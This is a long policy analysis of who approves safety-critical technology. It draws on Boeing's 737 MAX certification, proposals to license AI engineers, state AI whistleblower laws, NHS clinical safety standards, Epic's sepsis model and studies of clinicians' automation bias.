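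On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after authorities elsewhere had done so.

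In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. However, the process gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old model, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the delegated engineers who kept the simulator result and their own doubts within the company broke no reporting rule, because none existed. The FAA's unfinished review after the first crash also found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but no violations.

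### Pressure on both sides of the gate

In November 2016, four months before the MAX received its certificate, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. When members of Congress asked about the survey in 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. However, 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

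Engineers can feel pressured without approving anything unsafe, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But later surveys found much the same. In 2019, 44% reported undue pressure and 37% were worried about retaliation, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a 2022 survey, also described there, 49% thought that interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse. In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties, accusing Boeing of pressuring delegated staff at its South Carolina plant (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*). A year later the agency wrote to Boeing that the company's culture seemed to make it harder for members of the unit to speak openly to the FAA, according to extracts published by Stars and Stripes (2021).

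FAA employees also felt pressure from the industry. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff contacted had replied. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The committee's staff also found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Government employees are more independent of Boeing than its own staff, but the company was able to influence them too.

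### Reform, and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who do the certification work. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve new members of a company's unit individually, which restores part of the older system. It prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work and provides for civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can control a critical function without a pilot's command, a description that fits MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.

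The law also created a panel of experts to examine delegation and safety culture, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who is furloughed first. Prohibiting interference evidently protects engineers less when the company still controls their pay. The panel also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

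The FAA took back full control of airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors began doing the work in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA decided to return the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes because the two groups made similar findings. The change took effect on 20 July 2026, according to Corry (2026), in *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*.

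Comparing Boeing's findings with the FAA's was a sensible test that other industries could copy. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, so they had a strong reason to be careful. The test also covered only the final checks on individual planes, which can catch a badly fitted part but would not have caught MCAS, because it was part of the approved design. The FAA says that its inspectors can now spend more time finding defects earlier in production. The January 2024 accident, in which a panel blew off a MAX in mid-flight, shows why that work is needed. An inspector general's audit, described in *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, also found weaknesses in how the agency identifies and resolves production problems.

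### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, cited this record in May 2019, two months after the second crash.

This impressive record is not enough to show whether a company unit is a good gatekeeper. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and many of the planes in service were certified before company units replaced individual appointments. The figure also excludes both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

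A better argument is that replacing Boeing's engineers with government ones could mean that fewer people notice a fault. Boeing's delegated engineers asked about the MAX's single sensor and the repeated activations years before the crashes. An outside inspector who knew the software less well might not have thought to ask. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a fire and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. The engineers' expertise was valuable, but they needed a way to take an unresolved doubt to someone outside Boeing.

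Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors argued the opposite in February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate. They objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and wrote that trusting a profit-making company always to judge itself correctly "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their warning looked well founded two years later.

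### What AI could borrow from aviation

Safety staff at an AI company, like Boeing's delegated engineers, know the product well but depend on the company for their pay. If a government ever authorised such staff to certify models, it could choose them individually, protect their pay and require them to report alarming test results even when no form requires it. Some reformers propose personal licences for AI engineers, which they could lose if they certified a model improperly.

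AI rules could also create the incentive that Boeing faced in 2013. If a new model needs a full review and an update does not, developers will be tempted to call new models updates. A regulator would need to decide for itself what counts as new, and to review a system again when its developer expands it after testing, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Aviation's standards are harder to transfer to AI. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. When the engineer asked about the sensor in 2015, Boeing could have checked the answer against that written principle. AI has few tests this clear, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. A government that delegated certification under these conditions would let the company decide both how much risk the public should accept and whether its product met that limit.

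AI regulators also cannot rely on grounding as much as aviation regulators can. The FAA could ground every MAX in the United States within a day. A government with the legal power could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but it could not recall one that people have already downloaded. It might also not learn that anything was wrong. Investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, but a family that loses its benefits because a system wrongly flagged it may never find out that software was involved. An AI regulator would therefore have fewer chances to correct a mistaken approval, which is a reason to demand more evidence before giving one.

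## Proposals to license AI engineers

Boeing's delegated engineers were supposed to protect the public, but Boeing chose them and set their pay. Supporters of licensing would still let AI engineers decide whether a system is safe to deploy, but would require them to hold a licence that their employer could not grant or revoke. A licence is legal permission to practise a profession, so a doctor who loses one cannot simply move to another hospital. Engineers facing the same penalty would have more reason to fear approving a dangerous system than displeasing a manager.

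The most detailed plan is *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Its first example is the rush of AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020, some of which went from design to use on patients within four weeks. Researchers who later examined 62 of the models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames basic engineering errors, which would count as malpractice under the plan. A policy adviser mentioned the idea at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024, before the final article came out, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

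### What the licence would involve

Very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would first make these courses a condition of accreditation. Graduates would then need a licence from a new federal board to build AI products commercially. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need one, just as a doctor doing laboratory research is not practising medicine.

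The board would also decide what AI engineering includes. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether testing one would. That is a significant gap because release decisions depend on the evidence testers produce.

The profession would write its own code of conduct, covering technical practice as well as ethics. Sharma's model for the code is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, trying out draft standards and taking public comments. An engineer's colleagues or members of the public could report breaches to a disciplinary tribunal, which could fine the engineer, require more training, limit the engineer to certain kinds of work, or revoke the licence.

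Finally, people harmed by a system could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the engineer. Courts would apply the standard of customary care, asking other experts whether the engineer did what competent members of the profession do. This would protect a careful engineer whose system fails anyway, and one who follows a minority approach with respectable support. But if the whole industry tests too little, an engineer who does the same could still meet the standard. Sharma relies on the written code to set a higher minimum, so the scheme's strictness would depend on the people who write that code.

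### Refusing an employer

A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean substandard care, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. Sharma wants AI engineers to have the same defence. If the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, for example, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so they would have a reason not to push staff into risky work. An engineer who quit would keep the licence and could show it to investors or a new employer.

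At present, a worried researcher at a frontier developer can object, and perhaps be overruled, or resign. A right to refuse would be useful, but it would achieve little if the company could give the work to a colleague. The same code would bind the colleague, which should settle clear cases, but in doubtful ones the company could look for the licence holder on its staff who is most willing to do the work.

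Accounting shows that this danger is real. Arthur Andersen's auditors belonged to a licensed profession with duties to investors, but they still did not tell Enron's audit committee about their discomfort. Sharma cites accounting as a success because each financial crisis pushed the profession towards better standards. That is a fair reading of the long run, but investors lost money in the crises that led to those improvements.

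### What an engineer's seal means

Civil engineering already has a version of what Sharma proposes. American states license professional engineers, and *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the usual requirements. A candidate needs an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience and recommendations from other licensed engineers, and must pass two exams, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on professional practice. A licensed engineer may approve road or building designs that a state agency has to review. Hundreds of people may work on a design, but only the person who authorises its submission needs a licence. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had one, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, few of whom had to sign anything for the state.

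The engineer approves a design by putting a personal seal on it. Sharma illustrates what the seal means with the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway that a colleague was managing, assuming the colleague would catch any mistake. He argued afterwards that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee found instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

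Sharma would apply this rule to AI, so that whoever gives final approval is responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Boeing's chief project engineer approved the expansion of MCAS on the 737 MAX without knowing that it relied on one sensor. Under this rule, an engineer who expected to be held responsible for the whole design would have had a strong reason to ask how MCAS worked.

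Licensing AI engineers would require frontier developers to change how they approve releases. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives approve releases and safety staff only advise them. Either the executives would need licences, or a licensed engineer would need the power to stop a release the chief executive wanted.

### The Texas licence and the failed exam

In the United States, Texas has already tried to license software engineers. Since 1937, the state has required a licence of anyone who uses "engineer" as a professional title, and in June 1998 its engineering board voted to add software engineering as a specialty. Opponents introduced a bill in 1999, which died in committee. According to the text published by the Texas Legislature, it would have stopped the board from issuing these licences until the board had acted on an advisory committee's recommendations.

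Some opponents had predicted that companies would leave Texas. *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002), by a member of the board's advisory committee, found no evidence that any had. But companies had little reason to leave, since only 44 people held the licence in May 2002, even though the state let people with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, skip both exams.

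The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, opposed licensing altogether. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the ACM council's decision of May 1999, argues that no test could show that a person's programs would never endanger the public. "We do not have building codes for programs," it states. The council also worried that organisations funded by licence fees saw software as a growth market.

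Knight and Leveson led an ACM task force that unanimously reached the same conclusion. To pass the fundamentals exam, candidates would have had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, leaving less time for computer science. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, and most states granted licences for life. The strongest objection was that nearly every state exempted engineers employed by companies. Since companies write almost all safety-critical software, the law would not have covered the people it was meant for.

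There were also serious arguments for licensing. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in products such as aircraft and medical devices, so the reasons for licensing other professionals now applied to software developers. Laplante had written against licensing as late as 2005 but changed his mind, partly after reading a history of how American doctors came to need licences (*Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, 2014). He later chaired the committee that wrote a national exam. The Texas board and several engineering societies, including the National Society of Professional Engineers, had developed the exam together, according to the society's magazine (*NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018).

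Twelve people took the first software engineering licensing exam in April 2013, and six passed. By the following year, forty states required a licence for certain software engineers, but Laplante expected the requirement to apply to only a very small percentage of the workforce. Demand for the exam never grew. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for the states, counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings, or about 16 a year, and 19 more registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it ended this one after April 2019. IEEE-USA, another of the societies behind the exam, blamed the fundamentals test that candidates had to pass first, saying that many competent software engineers were unprepared for it. Those who are prepared for that test can still take an exam in computer engineering.

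So few people needed a licence that we cannot tell from this history whether licences make software safer. The history does show that engineers will not get a licence unless the law or their employers require it. Sharma's proposed licence would be compulsory for commercial work, which removes the exemption that defeated the earlier effort. But it would also cover everyone who builds a product, whereas in civil engineering only the person who signs off on the work needs a licence. Licensing only the people who sign would be cheaper and might achieve most of the benefit.

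### Is there enough to examine?

The ACM's objection about building codes still has force. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a code can prohibit the worst practices long before it is complete. This reply is persuasive for ordinary mistakes like those in the Covid-19 tools, where experts agreed afterwards on what had gone wrong, but less so for frontier models. OpenAI's staff are still learning how to measure deception, so an examiner could hardly test whether a candidate measures it correctly. A licence therefore makes more sense today for someone who builds hospital software than for someone who decides whether the next general-purpose model is safe.

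Licensing would also not settle policy questions. A code could require the engineer who built the benefits model to report how often it wrongly flags people with irregular earnings, but it could not determine how many of these errors to accept.

### Large teams, and code that AI writes

Large AI systems have no single author. Knight and Leveson asked whether a licensing law should cover requirements writers, testers and project managers as well as programmers. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, which makes the question harder. A programming exam would test candidates on something they seldom do at work.

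The engineer's seal deals with much of this because it shows who approved the work, not who produced it. A structural engineer may seal drawings that other people made. The main difficulty is volume, since nobody can read everything that a team of AI agents writes in a week. The engineer's duty would have to cover the evidence for approving the system, such as the tests, the limits on what it may do and the plan for monitoring it.

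Even then, few people may want to sign for a system that nobody fully understands. Knight and Leveson reported malpractice premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. They also feared that juries and insurers, rather than engineers, would define good practice. Sharma's standard of customary care would partly address this fear, because courts would defer to the profession's experts, but insurers could still charge more for practices they disliked.

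### Foreign work and closed professions

Unlike a bridge, an AI model can be trained in one country and sold in another. Lawmakers could therefore require a licensed engineer's signature before a foreign company sells a model to Americans. New York's new AI law similarly covers models that developers deploy or operate in the state, wherever they built them. A signature requirement would do little about a model that anyone can download free from a foreign website.

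Economists usually complain that members of a profession use licensing to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to defend. American cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Doctors have used their control of medical boards to limit entry, and the boards, short of money and staff, discipline too few of them. Sharma proposes limiting practising engineers to half the seats on the AI board, funding the board properly, and having a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

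Sharma also argues that licensing individuals favours newcomers more than licensing companies or models would, because an engineer with proven credentials could leave a large employer and start a rival. That may be true of engineers who already have a licence. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that many competent software engineers have no computing degree. A rule that required one would exclude them. Texas's waiver for long experience would be worth copying.

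An oath would avoid most of these drawbacks. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes one. Suskind, a surgeon, knows how much an oath can mean to those who take it. But doctors can also lose their licences, and an engineer with only an oath would have little leverage with a manager who insisted on a release date.

### Whistleblower laws as a partial substitute

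California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires engineers to hold a licence. California and Illinois instead protect some employees who report dangers.

California's whistleblower protection has applied since January 2026. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and share reports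 with directors every quarter.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes large gaps in the law. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it is unclear whether that means a small safety team or much of the company. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Contractors often do red-teaming, but legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state can fine a company that retaliates up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue for damages.

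New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, went further than California by protecting contractors and corporate officers as well as employees. The amended version that the governor signed in March 2026 removed the whole section containing these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Employees in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, which in some ways is better than California's special one. It protects workers who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the law also protects a worker who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such a practice, even if the practice is legal. This is close to the right of refusal Sharma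 wants, and it requires no exam or licensing board.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely copies California's protections. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, StateScoop reports. The state's older Whistleblower Act protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity only if they believe in good faith that it would break the law. An engineer in Chicago who thought a lawful release could kill thousands of people might therefore be protected for reporting it, but that provision would not protect them for refusing to work on it.

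Whistleblower laws let employees speak but do not require them to. The Boeing engineers who kept the alarming simulator result inside the company would not have broken any of these three states' rules. A developer can also deploy a model while an employee's complaint is still open, because it does not need that employee's approval. A legislature could go further without creating a new profession. It could require a named engineer to sign the safety case for each major release and give that engineer New York's right to refuse. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a signature from the outside auditor who checks a large developer's compliance each year, but not from anyone who built the model.

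## Clinical safety officers and doctors in hospitals

England already expects a named clinician, not an engineer, to approve a safety case before a hospital uses new software. Two National Health Service (NHS) standards set out the rule. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use their products. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with training in clinical risk management and current registration with a body such as the General Medical Council.

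This is close to the licensed gatekeeper that Sharma wants for AI. A doctor who approves unsafe software risks losing a registration that the hospital did not grant and cannot revoke. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), from a consultancy that sells clinical safety services, says this adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes clinicians think hard about a risky product. But registration only shows that someone is fit to practise medicine, nursing or a similar profession, so the officer has to learn about software and risk separately. Safehand also finds the standard ambiguous about who qualifies, since it asks only for registration with a body "relevant to their training and experience".

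The manufacturer writes one safety case for the product and can reuse it for every customer. Each hospital must then write its own, because software that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another with different equipment or habits.

### One product through the hazard log

Paige Prostate, made by the American company Paige, looks for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies. Three NHS trusts have tried it. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work at one of them. The team included computer scientists from York, pathologists from Oxford and two Paige employees, so it was not independent of the manufacturer.

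The team began by mapping how the hospital would use the software. Laboratory staff stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. The software labels each slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious point and estimates the cancer's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is. A pathologist can press an "AI button" to see these results and then makes the diagnosis.

Next, the team asked what would happen if the output were missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. This produced a list of eight hazards. For each one, the hazard log gives the possible causes, the controls that should prevent or limit harm, and a risk rating that combines probability and severity. Five of the entries, simplified, are:

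| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Controls include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | Further laboratory tests; pathologist decides |
| Software flags a healthy slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | Further laboratory tests; pathologist decides |
| Software marks healthy tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate | Training; pathologist decides |
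| Software and pathologist disagree on the grade | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | Training; pathologist decides |
| Results arrive late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Error messages; pathologist works without AI |

One cause on the list was the hospital's own privacy measure. The hospital did not want Paige to see patients' identities, so its systems removed them from the slides and matched the results to the patients afterwards. This meant that one man's result could end up in another man's record, so the team created a unique link for each patient. Regulators had probably considered the general risk of matching slides to the wrong patient when they approved the product, but this cause arose from how the hospital connected the software to its own records.

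Pathologists also knew that missing cancer on one slide does not necessarily mean missing it in the patient. Clinicians take several samples from each man, and the laboratory cuts three sections from each sample and spreads them over two slides. If the software misses a tumour on one slide but finds it on others, the diagnosis may still be right. An engineer with only the software's error rate per slide could not have worked out how many patients its errors would harm.

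The safety case uses the hazard log as evidence that the software is safe to use at this site. Under DCB0160, a clinical safety officer must approve the safety documents, and the hospital must keep managing the risks once the software is in use. Paige Prostate had to pass the hospital's own validation, then a department review and a trust review.

The log shares a weakness with many others. It lists training as a control for all eight hazards and the pathologist's final decision as a control for seven, so the person who approves the system is relying on the people who will check its output. At University College London Hospitals, the developers of a tool that suggests entries for patients' records held workshops to identify hazards. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* reports that one of the three main risks they found was that clinicians would not check the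 suggestions properly.

### Whether hospitals follow the standards

Most NHS organisations do not have the required safety cases for most of their software. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations in early 2025 for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The 178 that gave usable answers had 14,747 deployments, counting each product once for every organisation that used it. Among the deployments for which organisations could report on safety documents, 17% had both required safety cases and 70% had neither. Only 13 organisations said all their products were fully assured, and 16 said none were.

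The study covered all kinds of health software, not just AI, and a product without a safety case may still be safe. The counts are also rough. Three trusts said they used only three digital products in the whole organisation, probably because their records were incomplete. Incomplete records are themselves a problem, since a safety officer cannot review a product without knowing that the hospital has it. No central body monitors compliance, so nobody had noticed how large the gap was.

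A follow-up analysis, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, published in August 2026, found that safety officers have little time for the work. Hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average. The earlier survey found an average of 107 deployments per trust, which works out at about 80 for each full-time officer. These figures probably overstate officers' capacity, because most do the job alongside other duties. At 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. These leaders may have the authority to stop a deployment, but they have the least time to examine it.

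The legal duty is weaker than the word "must" in the standards suggests. Oskrochi and colleagues describe compliance as a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies are currently required to "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has created a stronger duty to comply, which came into force in July 2025 and was extended to technology suppliers in February 2026. NHS England is likely to apply this duty to the standards when it revises them. It consulted on the standards until 11 September 2026, and its official listing, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still listed DCB0160 as active in July 2026.

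The current versions of both standards date from 2018. Khozam, a lead pharmacist at an NHS trust, argues that they suit software with fixed rules, because they assume that a system behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks (Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*). NHS England agrees that they do not deal adequately with AI. The Paige case shows that a capable team can still use the standards' method for AI, at least when the model stays the same between updates. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products and clearer penalties for ignoring them.

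### What clinicians found in Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of specialists exposing a faulty medical model involves Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic offered hospitals a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients are more likely to survive sepsis if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of hospitals used the model.

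In its documents, Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would produce a value of 0.5. Hospitals had little independent evidence to check this claim against, because the model was proprietary.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), doctors and data scientists at the University of Michigan, examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with whether the patient went on to meet clinical criteria for sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

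At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of them involved sepsis. The other 6,128 (88%) were false alarms, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group such a system is supposed to help, but they made up 7% of the sepsis cases.

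Anyone trained in statistics could have calculated these figures, but deciding what counted as sepsis and when a warning came too late to be useful required clinical knowledge. The timing mattered because the original model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may add nothing.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested this directly. It found that the model had an area under the curve of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as guessing when the study also excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis. The model had apparently been detecting doctors' suspicions as well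 as patients' symptoms.

Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first. The 2021 figures come from an old version at one hospital, so a hospital that uses the new version needs to run its own test.

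The episode is good evidence that specialists can find faults a developer has missed or not disclosed, but weaker evidence that they will find them in time. Every hospital that bought the model employed doctors who understood sepsis, but hundreds of hospitals were using it before the Michigan team published its results. Most hospitals do not have researchers who can spare months to test a product that is already running.

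### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Once a system is in use, doctors are supposed to catch its mistakes. Even trained doctors often fail to do so in experiments where researchers deliberately give them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

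The doctors who received only normal advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half the cases in the second group had correct advice, so the effect in the other half was presumably larger. The trial was small, and newer language models make fewer mistakes than the one it used. But the trial measured how doctors respond to a confident wrong answer, and they may become less watchful as such answers become rarer.

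Specialists also sometimes follow wrong AI advice in their own field. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance. But the study also found an automation bias rate of 7%, based on occasions when wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

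Two studies from 2023 had found similar effects. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians, whose diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. An ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points among participants who were also shown what the biased model had based its answer on, so the explanations did little to help them notice the fault.

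In the other study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. The most experienced classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

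Researchers in such experiments plant more errors than a good product would make, and no real patient suffers if a participant is careless. However, in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026) also report automation bias in borderline cases during ordinary work at their hospital in the English Midlands, after it introduced software that detects fractures.

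In two of these studies, clinicians with ordinary AI advice did better on average than clinicians alone, so these findings don't mean that doctors should work without AI. But a doctor's approval is much weaker protection when the software is wrong, which is when hospitals want that protection.

### Approving a system and checking its output

Hospitals use clinicians to judge AI systems in two roles that are easy to confuse, and someone who is good at one is not necessarily good at the other. A safety officer judges a system before launch and again after major changes, and can study the test results, consult engineers and reject the product. A pathologist or emergency doctor judges one output at a time, often with patients waiting and the software's answer already on the screen.

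The safety officer's job includes deciding how far to rely on the doctors who will check the output. If a hazard log records that the pathologist makes the final decision, the officer should ask how often pathologists notice when the software is wrong. Before launch, a hospital could have several of them report on old cases with a few errors planted in the software's output and count how many they catch. An engineer would want similar evidence before relying on an alarm or a backup sensor.

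Training, time and authority are the usual remedies for inattentive checking. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Training is worth providing, but 20 hours of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. That trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the problem without removing it. Hospitals do not always provide even that much training. When Adesuyi and colleagues looked back at two AI systems at their hospital, they judged that staff preparation had been 60% complete at the start for one and 40% for the other.

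More time to check AI advice would probably help, though less than one might expect. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. Hospitals also buy many AI tools to save time, which makes that time hard to set aside.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are an example of this conflict. The software can invent details or leave out important ones. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* therefore tells hospitals to assign a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and make sure users review and approve the output before acting on it. In a trial at several NHS sites, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, a scribe saved emergency department staff an average of six minutes on a task that had taken twelve. The hospital's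 *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the technology could free emergency capacity worth £658 million across England. The estimate assumes clinicians use 80% of the time saved to see more patients, which leaves little for reading the notes more carefully.

The trial did not establish how well clinicians caught the scribe's errors. In an earlier phase, assessors scored the quality of notes and letters, but they disagreed so much that the hospital dropped the scoring and relied on surveys and interviews in the main trial. Clinicians said the notes had become more accurate, but they could not report errors they had overlooked.

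The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating while the effects on safety remain poorly understood, and that ways of reporting AI incidents may not yet be mature enough to reveal new risks. HSSIB's chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, has said that many of its past investigations found that organisations introducing new IT had not always identified the safety risks, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*.

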